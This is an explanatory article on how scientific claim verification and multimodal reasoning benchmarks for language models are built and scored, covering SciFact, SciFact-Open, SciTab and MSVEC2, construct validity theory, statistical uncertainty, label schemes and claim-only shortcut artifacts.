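# Scientific claim verification and multimodal reasoning benchmarks for language models: what they measure and how far their scores can be trusted

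## What a benchmark score is and what makes a reading of it valid

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Two kinds of benchmark test how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, handle scientific evidence. In claim verification benchmarks, a model receives a scientific claim and some evidence (a passage of text, a table or a figure) and must judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Multimodal reasoning benchmarks contain questions that should require both an image and text to answer. Developers publish scores on tests like these, and people deciding whether to use a model tend to treat the scores as measures of what it can do.

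In a hypothetical claim verification item, the claim is that a drug lowered systolic blood pressure more than a placebo did, and the evidence is a trial abstract in which blood pressure fell by 4 points in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group. The model must answer "supported" or "refuted", though some benchmarks add a third verdict for evidence that does not settle the matter. The label, or the answer the benchmark counts as correct, is "refuted". It depends only on how the supplied evidence bears on the claim, so it would stay the same even if ten larger trials had found that the drug works.

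In an image question, also invented, the model receives a line graph of two bacterial cultures growing over 24 hours and must choose the hour when culture B overtakes culture A from 6, 9, 12 and 15. The curves cross at 12, so 12 is the label.

### From answers to a score

A program extracts the verdict or chosen option from the model's text and compares it with the label. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Accuracy is the mean of these scores over all items, so it does not show how the model reached its answers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) expresses the same calculation in terms of error. For a model f and n items with contents xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the empirical error is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures the gap between answer and label. If ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss, accuracy is one minus the empirical error.

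Accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than another. If 80 of 100 claims are labeled "supported" and 20 "refuted", a program that always answers "supported" without reading anything scores 80%. Its macro-F1 is lower, because macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, however common the label is. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). For a given label, precision (P) is the share of the model's verdicts with that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the items with that label that the model finds. For "supported", the program has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.89. For "refuted", its F1 is 0 because it finds none of the refuted claims. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.44.

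The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% with two verdicts, 33% with three, and 25% with four answer options. Evaluators can compare scores across formats by computing (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the accuracy and c the chance level, so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. An accuracy of 70% on four-option image questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60, while 70% on two-verdict claims becomes (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40. The correction accounts only for guessing that picks each answer equally often. The program that always answers "supported" therefore still gets (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60, the same as a model that answers 70% of the image questions correctly.

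A score also depends on which items are in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, imagined pool and estimates how far the score would typically move with another draw. When each answer is either right or wrong, this estimate, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of items. In one of Miller's examples, a model scores 65.5% on 5,000 questions. The standard error is 0.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 64.2% to 66.8%. With 200 questions, the standard error would be 3.4 points and the interval would run from about 59% to 72%.

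The formula rests on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many independent observations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred items. Benchmark items are also not always independent. Several questions about one passage, or several claims about one figure, carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading comprehension test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 when the calculation accounted for this grouping.

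### Where construct validity comes from

A score can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" while working out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl, who had both served on the committee, explained the term at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). For them, a construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show up in test performance.

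Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a "test X" that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if the test's author claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone could object that it measures academic ambition and that ambitious students take failure harder. Cronbach and Meehl then add that X correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers, at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The ambition explanation now looks weak. The anxiety interpretation remains plausible, provided that the current theory of anxiety predicts this pattern.

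Like anxiety, "scientific reasoning" in a language model has no undisputed independent measure to check a test against. The case that a benchmark measures it therefore has to rest on a pattern of evidence and on ruling out rival explanations of the scores. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'", and that the task is to state the degree of validity. They also repeated a point that applies rather well to model training: if coaching improves pupils' test scores but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

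Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test. He named two main threats. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow, as when a benchmark for "scientific claim verification" contains only claims about drug trials. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct affects scores. For example, heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge lower the scores of poor readers. Clues in an item's format can raise scores, as can material that some test takers already know. In the study of language models, these two causes of higher scores are called shortcuts and contamination. A shortcut is a cue that yields correct answers without the ability the item was built to test, and contamination is a model's exposure to test items, their answers or their source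 material.

Messick's position has become the professional norm. The standards of the American testing associations, quoted in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. We therefore can't judge whether a benchmark is valid until someone says what they want to conclude from its scores.

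### Four kinds of evidence

A benchmark has content validity if its items are a fair sample of the domain. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point to benchmarks that borrow questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. AIME forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from them would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

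Criterion validity is the extent to which scores correlate with an outcome outside the test that people care about for its own sake. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks but uses a block test because it predicts something useful. For AI, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the predictive form of criterion validity as whether the score forecasts performance in deployment. A claim verification benchmark would have evidence of predictive validity if the models that ranked highest on it also made the fewest mistakes when editors used them to check submitted manuscripts.

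Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four that were sensitive to answer format, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks ranked the models in broadly similar orders. Among benchmarks for social bias, and among those for refusing harmful requests, many pairs of rankings were nearly unrelated and some were negatively correlated. The bias tests may still be well made, since "bias" may cover several traits that are not correlated with one another.

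Discriminant evidence is a lack of strong agreement with measures of something else, and here the reasoning benchmarks did worse. Their rankings correlated with those from knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another. This makes the convergent evidence much weaker, because agreement among reasoning tests cannot show that they measure reasoning in particular if knowledge tests agree with them just as well. Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct response is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that merely reasons badly. Accuracy rankings on BBQ correlated more strongly with those from reasoning tests than with those from other bias tests.

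Test format also mattered. In a regression with both factors, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). All the discriminant results need some caution because Desai and colleagues did not first remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a strong model's scores on every test. Removing it properly is hard because latent factor models, which estimate a few underlying abilities from many scores, often end up tracking model size, as Kearns (2025) found in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

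### The chain from answers to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane recast validity as something closer to an argument with steps. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* lists four steps in his scheme: scoring, generalisation to the rest of the test domain, extrapolation to the real world, and implications for a decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the approach to benchmarks and summarise it as M(F) ∧ A → I. The measurements of a set of models, together with assumptions A, imply an inference I, which does not follow without the assumptions. People cite benchmark scores as proof of abilities, so the ability should have its own step, making five in total. Suppose a model correctly judges 840 of 1,000 claims, each against the abstract of a paper.

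1. **From the answers to a score.** The 84% has to reflect the verdicts the model gave and whether they were right. Wrong labels break this link, and so does a program that misreads the answers. When Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier evaluation project, the average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four that demand an exact match to a free-form answer, probably because different prompts led to differently formatted replies. (Only three models were common to both projects, so the figures are rough.)

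2. **From the score to performance on similar items.** Freiesleben and Zezulka give three sufficient conditions: the items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. Training on the test items violates the first condition. Many claims from the same few papers violate the second. All three can be relaxed somewhat, at the price of wider error margins.

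3. **From similar items to the ability.** The conclusion is now that the model can judge whether evidence supports a scientific claim. A shortcut breaks the link even if the score would hold up perfectly on fresh items, because the fresh items would contain the same cue. Narrow content breaks it too: success with abstracts is thin evidence about tables and figures.

4. **From the ability to performance in use.** A journal's claims may be longer than the benchmark's, and someone may have to find the evidence first. The base rate (the share of cases of a given kind, such as unsupported claims) may also differ, and with it the share of the model's warnings that are correct. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmarks seldom give a good estimate of performance on related real-world tasks.

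5. **From performance in use to a decision.** An accurate forecast of error rates does not tell an editor whether to adopt the model. That depends on the harm done by a missed false claim and by a false alarm, and on how well the existing reviewers do. A forecast that leaves out the costly kind of error breaks the link. Messick would add the unintended effects of relying on the score at all.

Strength in one link does not make up for weakness in another. Going from 1,000 claims to 100,000 would make the estimate of performance on similar items extremely precise, but it would not strengthen the inference from that performance to the ability. In such cases, Freiesleben and Zezulka advise narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. If only the first two links hold, the 84% supports a forecast of roughly 84% on more claims of the same sort.

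### What 445 benchmarks reported

Bean and colleagues examined how much of this evidence benchmark makers supply. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, which contained 46,114 articles up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 articles, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, cut these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. One reviewer coded each article using a detailed questionnaire on the phenomenon tested, the task, the metric and the claims. The table gives the share of articles that fell short on each point. In most rows, this is 100% minus the published share.

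| Shortcoming | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of the phenomenon | 21.8% |
| Contested definition (among those that gave one) | 47.8% |
| Items chosen at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| No uncertainty estimate or statistical test in comparing results | 84.0% |
| No evidence offered for construct validity | 46.6% |
| No comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 64.8% |
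| No human baseline | 67.6% |
| Neither realistic in itself nor compared with a more realistic setting | 68.8% |

The last row of the table overstates how many articles gave evidence that the ability a benchmark measures carries over to real use. According to the review's questionnaire data, only 23 articles compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. The row also counts another 119 articles because the reviewers judged their benchmarks realistic as they stood.

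Some of the other figures are less reliable. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues corrected their agreement for chance with the same formula as above, using observed agreement in place of accuracy. The average over all questions was a moderate 0.52. On whether a paper defines its phenomenon, however, the reviewers agreed only 53.7% of the time, or 0.07 after correction, which is barely better than chance. Corrected agreement on how items were sampled was 0.12. The finding on statistical tests is safer, because even with substantial miscoding, a large majority of papers would still lack them. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review. And the reviewers coded what articles reported, so a benchmark may support a sound reading even if its paper contains no argument for its validity.

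Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations based on the review. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon being measured, keep unrelated skills such as output formatting from affecting the score, choose items that represent the task, and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They should also prepare for contamination (for instance, by holding some items back), use statistical methods to compare models, analyse models' errors, and explicitly justify the benchmark's construct validity.

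Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics word problems. It does fairly well, because its creators wrote the problems from scratch, defined the task clearly and reported variation over repeated runs. However, it had no hidden items, and contamination has probably inflated later scores. Bean and colleagues still judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They are more hesitant to treat its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning", since the problems also test reading comprehension and arithmetic.

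## What it means for evidence to support a scientific claim

Evidence supports a claim if an informed reader who accepts the evidence should also accept the claim, and refutes it if that reader should reject the claim. Benchmark makers take much of this definition from SciFact, a dataset of biomedical claims introduced in *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020). For every "supports" or "refutes" label, SciFact's annotators had to mark a rationale, a minimal set of sentences that an expert could reasonably judge to settle the claim when read in the context of the abstract.

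Few abstracts settle a claim by their wording alone, so readers have to judge what can reasonably be inferred from them. One SciFact claim is that rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies, and the abstract reports that feeding rapamycin to adult *Drosophila* extended their life span. The reader has to know that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly and accept longer life as a sign of slower aging. The annotators accepted it, but a stricter reader could object that a drug might extend life by preventing a single fatal disease.

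A model may therefore use background knowledge to interpret the evidence, but not to replace it. In an example from *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, 2026), GPT-4o was given the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol" with no evidence and answered "refuted". Statins do lower cholesterol, but the correct label was "not enough information".

A "supported" label means that a particular abstract backs the claim, which doesn't establish that the claim is true. Wadden and colleagues chose the simpler task of comparing a claim with one abstract at a time because, they say, labeling it true or false would take a systematic review by a team of experts. A single abstract can support a claim that nearly all specialists reject. The label also doesn't measure the quality of the study. If a trial with 12 patients and no control group reports that a drug relieved pain, its abstract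 can get the same label as that of a large randomised trial. The label is therefore more useful for checking a citation than for deciding whether to believe a claim.

### Four hard cases

One abstract can support a claim while another contradicts it, and both labels can be right because each describes a different pair of claim and abstract. In *SciFact-Open*, a larger version of SciFact, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) found conflicting evidence for 16 of the 81 claims that had at least two relevant abstracts. For example, most of the evidence was against the claim that alcohol reduces cancer risk, but one abstract indicated a lower risk of thyroid cancer.

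As in that example, papers that seem to contradict each other are often about different things. Annotators compared the scope of the claim and the evidence in 206 pairs and found a mismatch in 91. For instance, an abstract about survival from gynecological cancer supports only a special case of the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care.

A single verdict for the whole claim requires an extra rule. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) describes a system that answers "not enough information" when web sources conflict with the document it was given. This is cautious, but the answer does not distinguish a lack of evidence from strong evidence on both sides.

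Suppose a journal retracts the paper supporting a claim because the data were fabricated. The abstract's wording hasn't changed, so it still supports the claim under SciFact's definition, even though there is no longer a reason to trust it. If the supplied evidence included the retraction notice, the best verdict would be "not enough information", since fabricated data don't show that a claim is false. A model that answered "refuted" because its training data included the retraction would be marked wrong, even though a researcher would want the warning.

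**The claim is hedged.** "The drug may lower blood pressure" needs less support than "the drug lowers blood pressure", so a small, promising trial could be enough for the first but not the second. The hedged claim is also harder to refute, because a trial of 40 patients that finds no significant effect does little to rule out that the drug *may* work. Hedges in the evidence matter just as much, since an abstract that says only that a drug may help does not support the claim that it does.

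Evidence may not settle a claim that uses a vague term such as "large margin" or "competitive". Suppose a paper says that its method beats a baseline by a large margin, and the accuracies are 84% and 81%. The evidence shows that the method did better, but readers may disagree about whether three points is a large margin. "Competitive" is even vaguer, because authors use it for results slightly better or slightly worse than a rival's.

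Researchers handle vague wording in different ways. *Table-Text Alignment* (2025) lists "a large margin" among the subjective expressions that made claims about tables hard to annotate. A validator prompt in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) rejects words like "better" and "comparable" unless the claim gives a measurable criterion. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset for general fact-checking, has an extra label for claims that are too vague. *SciLens* (2026), a verification system, keeps vague claims and judges words like "similar" and "slightly" by the main trend in the data, but checks words like "all" and "highest" strictly. Excluding vague claims makes labels more reliable but makes a benchmark's claims less like those in real papers. If vague claims stay in without an agreed threshold, their labels partly depend on the annotators'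 personal judgment.

### How SciFact was built and scored

Wadden and colleagues selected articles with at least 10 citations from well-regarded journals, such as *Nature* and *JAMA*, then sampled sentences citing them in later papers. Annotators turned each citation sentence into up to three claims, each about one aspect of a scientific entity or process. For example, they had to split a claim about how far virus droplets travel and how long they stay in the air into two. While writing the claims, annotators did not see the cited abstract, so they couldn't borrow its wording.

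Scientists usually cite papers that agree with them, so this method produces few refuted claims. To get more, an expert in language processing wrote negations of existing claims, avoiding obvious clues such as the word "not". As a result, many of the refuted claims are deliberate reversals of a finding. Real citation errors may be subtler, as when an author applies a result in mice to people. A model good at spotting reversals may miss them.

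Annotators compared claims they had not written with the cited abstracts and chose "supports", "refutes" or "no information". A second annotator independently labeled 232 of the pairs, and agreement was 0.75 after correction for chance. The dataset has 1,409 claims: 556 supported, 337 refuted and 516 labeled "no information". The "no information" label applies only to the abstract, and the full paper may well contain the missing evidence.

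In the full task, a system receives a claim and a collection of 5,183 abstracts. It has to find the relevant abstracts, decide whether each supports or refutes the claim, and select the sentences that justify the decision. The collection includes distractors, which are papers that the same article cites in a different paragraph and that often cover similar topics.

The main score is an F1 over abstracts. A returned abstract counts as correct if the annotators marked it as evidence and the system gives it the right label. A stricter version also requires the system to include a complete rationale among at most three selected sentences. Suppose there are 200 evidence abstracts and a system returns 150, of which 120 are correct. Its precision is 120/150 = 0.80, its recall is 120/200 = 0.60, and its F1 is 0.69. A system gets no direct credit for recognising that a claim lacks evidence, but it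 loses precision if it returns an abstract for such a claim. Separate scores count individual sentences and penalise unnecessary ones.

The 2020 baseline system scored 74.7 when it was given the right abstracts and 47.4 when it had to find them. Requiring a rationale lowered the first score by only two points and the second by one. At the time, failing to find the evidence could lower a system's score more than misjudging it. Many later studies supply the evidence and report only how well models choose the label, so their "SciFact scores" measure an easier task.

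### What changes with half a million abstracts

SciFact-Open uses 279 of the SciFact test claims but expands the collection to 500,000 abstracts. That makes about 140 million possible claim-abstract pairs, far too many for people to read. Wadden and colleagues therefore used pooling, a method from search engine research. They took the 250 pairs that each of four systems rated most likely to contain evidence, which came to 732 pairs without duplicates. Annotators found evidence in 251 of them. Adding 209 pairs from the original dataset brought the total to 460.

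Every pair outside this set counts as "not enough information", even if nobody has read it. This penalises a system for finding evidence that the four pooled systems missed. If a new system returns 100 pairs, of which 50 match the annotations, 20 are correct but unannotated and 30 are wrong, its measured precision is 50% when it should be 70%.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers rescored each pooled system without the evidence that it alone had contributed. Three of the four lost about 15% of their F1, with one falling from 50.3 to 42.3. The fourth, MultiVerS, barely changed because it had found little new evidence. The researchers advise comparing new systems with these reduced scores. A good deal of evidence probably remains to be found, since 154 of the 251 newly discovered pairs were each selected by only one of the four systems.

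All the systems did much worse than on the original SciFact. MultiVerS fell from 72.5 to 52.4, and the others lost between 16 and 32 points. Missing labels can't explain all of this, because the pooled systems' most confident predictions were checked. A fifth system's drop, from 71.2 to 41.4, is harder to interpret because that system was not in the pool. These results are from 2022 and the specialised models are now outdated, but unlabelled evidence is a problem for any benchmark with a collection too large to annotate.

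### Two labels or three

Some benchmarks drop the third label, so a model never has to recognise that the evidence is insufficient. *Pushing the Frontiers of Scientific Fact-Checking* (Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) introduces *SCINLP*, a dataset created from papers on language processing, in which all 7,033 claims are either supported or refuted. GPT-4 extracted the claims and wrote the contradictory versions.

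Other two-label schemes keep the insufficient cases but count them as refuted. *SciLens* returns "refuted" if the evidence contradicts a central part of the claim or if that part is missing or unclear. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) defends a similar merger by arguing that a claim carries the burden of proof, although it has a third label, "uncertain", for relevant evidence that doesn't resolve the question. This rule is sensible for someone who only wants to know whether to accept a claim. But under it, evidence that doesn't address whether a drug lowers blood pressure "refutes" both the claim that the drug does so and the claim that it doesn't.

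Merging contradicted claims with claims that only lack evidence also leaves an author unable to tell whether the claim needs correcting or may just need a better citation.

Merging the "refuted" and "not enough information" labels hides whether a model can identify refuted claims. Suppose a test set has 40 supported claims, 20 refuted claims and 40 without enough information. A model that recognises every supported claim but answers "not enough information" to all the others has 80% accuracy with three labels, and its macro-F1 is 0.60 because it finds no refuted claims. When the two labels are merged, its accuracy rises to 100%.

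Some models label contradicted claims "not enough evidence". *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested small open models on 2,035 claims with three labels. Llama 3.1 8B was slightly more accurate than Qwen3 8B (81.1% against 80.8%), but it found only 39% of the contradicted claims, while Qwen3 found 80%. Llama also had the lower macro-F1, at 0.72 against 0.79. It answered "not enough evidence" for 61 of the 152 contradicted claims. Merging those two labels would turn all 61 errors into correct answers, compared with about 28 for Qwen3, and so would increase Llama's lead in accuracy even though it is worse at detecting contradictions.

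Three labels work best with an explicit rule for choosing among them. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split a claim into conditions and mark the critical ones. If the evidence contradicts any critical condition, the verdict is "refutes". If it supports all of them, the verdict is "supports", and in all other cases it is "not enough information". They assume that endorsing an unsupported claim is the worst error, that wrongly rejecting a supported claim is less serious, and that abstaining carries no penalty. The last assumption is lenient, because someone usually has to check the claims left without a verdict.

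### Public claims: students against models

*Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues, December 2025) presents MSVEC2, a benchmark that tests truth and support separately. Its 138 claims come from fact-checking websites and science news. In the first task, the participant sees only the claim and judges whether it is true. In the second, the participant also sees a research abstract and decides whether it supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. About 74 of the claims are true, but only 50 come with a supporting abstract, so at least 24 true claims have an abstract that doesn't support them.

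The researchers compared five models with 23 college students, mostly in engineering, who were not allowed to look anything up. The table shows accuracy on the first task and F1 for each label on the second, where the models received no worked examples.

| | Truth (accuracy) | Supports (F1) | Refutes (F1) | Not enough information (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
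| GPT-3.5 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| o1 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

Every model beat the students at judging whether claims were true, but only GPT-4 clearly beat them at judging the abstracts as evidence. GPT-4o was the best at the first task but only slightly better than the students at the second, with an average F1 of 0.65 against 0.62. Adding one worked example with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's average to 0.79. Knowing which claims are true is evidently a poor substitute for reading the evidence, and the models may have seen some of the published fact-checks in training.

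The comparison with humans is rough. The survey had 70 claims, in five sessions of 14, so the students may not have judged all the claims that the models did. Only 28 claims have a refuting abstract, so one or two answers can noticeably change the F1 for that label. The students were also not experts, and all five models are now old.

### Finding the evidence in a whole paper

The tests so far give the model a claim that someone else has written. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAIM-BENCH, which requires a model to read a whole paper, identify its claims and link each one to its evidence. Four PhD students selected 100 AI papers from 2024, each at most 20 pages long, and marked the relevant passages, producing more than 300 claim-evidence pairs.

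The researchers tested six models in three ways: extracting claims and evidence in one pass, extracting claims and then evidence in separate passes, and searching for the evidence for one claim at a time. Taking each model's best results, F1 for finding claims ranged from 0.48 for Ministral-8B to 0.59 for Claude 3.5. Finding evidence was harder, with F1 from 0.35 for Phi-3.5 to 0.47 for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo found 69% of the marked evidence, but only 34% of the passages it returned matched the annotations. Searching claim by claim found more evidence but took much more computation, and it led some models to return very many claim-evidence pairs, including 639 from Claude and 659 from Llama.

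A perfect score is not a realistic target, because human annotators disagree with one another. When other annotators marked 30 of the papers again, their F1 agreement was 0.76 for claims and 0.66 for evidence. Corrected for chance, agreement on evidence was only 0.30. Some passages counted as false alarms by the models may therefore be good evidence that the annotators left unmarked, as in SciFact-Open. Despite the paper's title, these scores measure whether a model can find what authors present as evidence, not whether it can tell when that evidence is too weak.

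### Text-only scores in 2026

Text-only results from 2026 vary widely depending on the test and how researchers supply the evidence. All scores below are three-label macro-F1, in percent.

| Test | Published | Results |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact, evidence supplied (Kumar) | June 2026 | GPT-5: 77.9; GPT-4o: 85.6; fine-tuned Mistral-7B: 88.4 |
| HealthVer, health claims from search queries (Kumar) | June 2026 | GPT-5: 42.4; GPT-4o: 53.2; fine-tuned Mistral-7B: 65.2 |
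| PubMedFact1k, claims from biomedical questions (Vinod and Erk) | April 2026 | GPT-5 Mini: 68.5; o1: 71.2; Vinod and Erk's own system: 73.7 |
| SciFact and CliniFact combined (Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues) | November 2026 | Mistral 7B: 63.9; Llama 3.1 8B: 72.0; Qwen3 8B: 79.4 |

Mistral's lead on SciFact is misleading. Kumar supplied only the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, so every claim labeled "not enough information" had an empty evidence field. The fine-tuned models learned to link the empty field to that label and got a perfect F1 on it. On the other two labels, GPT-4o averages 87.3 and Mistral 82.6. The original SciFact baseline avoided the problem by supplying the most similar sentences from the abstract when no evidence was marked. HealthVer provides inconclusive evidence for "not enough information" claims, and the Mistral model trained on SciFact scored only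 20.1 on them.

All the contradicted claims in the combined test come from SciFact, and all the claims without enough evidence come from CliniFact, a set of clinical research claims. Differences between the two sources may therefore affect how well models appear to separate the labels.

Abdaljalil and colleagues report much lower SciFact results, with an accuracy of about 40% for all six models they tested, including GPT-5.2. The scores hardly differ because the same older model judged the evidence in every case. The labels also seem to have a problem. With the evidence check switched off, the system reached 100% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.333, which is possible only if every scored claim had the same label. These results therefore can't measure how well a model distinguishes the three labels.

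GPT-5's score of 77.9 is probably well below what the best models could achieve by late 2026. Kumar ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it often answered "not enough information" when the evidence supported the claim. Newer models have since appeared, and *SciTrue* (2026) found that two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, were the strongest single models on SciClaimEval, a benchmark of claims about tables and figures.

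## Whether a correct verdict shows that the whole claim was checked

Scientists rarely publish claims that their own evidence contradicts, so benchmark makers usually create refuted claims by editing true ones, as in *SciFact*. For *NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023), experts wrote true statements about breast cancer trial reports, then rewrote each one to make it false while keeping its style and length. *SciVer* (2025), a benchmark of claims about charts and tables, also inserts errors into true claims. A typical edit changes a number, reverses a trend or adds the word "not".

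### Verdicts without evidence

Edits like these can leave clues to the label in a claim's wording. Researchers look for such clues by training a classifier on claims and their labels without the evidence. If the classifier does better than always choosing the most common label, the claims alone help predict the labels.

The test comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), a simple classifier given only the hypotheses got 67% right on SNLI, a large set of crowd-written sentence pairs with three labels. Random guessing would get about 33%.

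Claim verification has the same problem to varying degrees. The table includes two results for FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles. The three-label result comes from *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019), and the two-label result from *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020). *FEVEROUS* (2021) is a later dataset that also uses Wikipedia tables as evidence.

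| Dataset | Labels | Claim-only accuracy | Always choosing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 3 | 61.7% | 33.3% |
| FEVER | 2 | 79.1% | about 50% |
| FEVEROUS | 3 | 58% | 56% |
| SciFact | 3 | 44.5% | about 41% |
| NLI4CT | 2 | 60.6% | 50% |

On FEVER with two labels, a model given the claim alone reached 79% accuracy, and adding the evidence raised this only to 92%. Much of the claim-only score came from negative phrases. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims. Background knowledge helped less. When Schuster and colleagues replaced a classifier's pretrained word representations with random ones, its accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%.

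The evidence on SciFact conflicts. Wadden and colleagues took the low claim-only score of 44.5% as reassurance that their negated claims contained no obvious clues. But *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking* (2022) reports a claim-only result well above the baselines, though some of that performance may reflect what the model learned about the topics in pretraining. *SCITAB* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) also reports that 85 of 100 sampled refuted SciFact claims simply added a negation word such as "not". That seems inconsistent with the 44.5% score. If 85% of refuted claims contained a negation and no other claims did, a classifier could get about 60% by answering "refuted" to those claims and "supported" to the rest. Perhaps many claims with other labels contain negations too.

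On NLI4CT, a model that saw only the statements got 60.6% accuracy, while the same model with the trial reports got 55%. This suggests that the statements contain some clues to the label, since always answering "entailed" gets only 50% on a balanced test. Jullien and colleagues concluded that the dataset has few clues, because the statement-only F1 of 0.626 was below the 0.66 from always choosing one label. Accuracy is the better comparison here, because the same strategy of always answering "entailed" gets an F1 of about 0.67. The 60.6% may be a little too high, since the researchers picked the training checkpoint that did best on the test set.

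Pairing each claim with contrasting evidence removes the advantage a classifier can get from reading the claim alone. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021), the same claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that doesn't, and a claim-only classifier got exactly 50%. The *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026) describes a scientific version, in which annotators edited the table or figure instead of the claim.

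### SciTab

Lu and colleagues' SciTab benchmark has 1,225 claims about tables in computer science papers. The supported claims are sentences from the papers. To create refuted claims, the researchers asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to reverse the meaning of each of these sentences with as few changes as possible, and annotators checked the results.

Keeping the changes small matters because text written by language models contains its own clues to the correct label. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had three models write new hypotheses for SNLI. Classifiers given only these hypotheses were 86% to 96% accurate, compared with 72% on hypotheses written by people. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

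In 2023, GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of 78 on SciTab with two labels and 65 with three. A trained annotator scored 92 and 85, though on only 40 and 60 claims. By 2025, GPT-4o had reached 88 on a two-label subset, but its correct verdicts were poor evidence that it had identified the relevant numbers. For *Table-Text Alignment*, annotators marked the smallest set of table cells needed to judge each claim, and models had to give both the verdict and the cells. On 100 claims, GPT-4o gave 88 correct verdicts but never selected exactly the marked cells. Even when a cell selection needed an F1 of only 50 to count as correct, GPT-4o got both the verdict and the cells right on only 30 claims.

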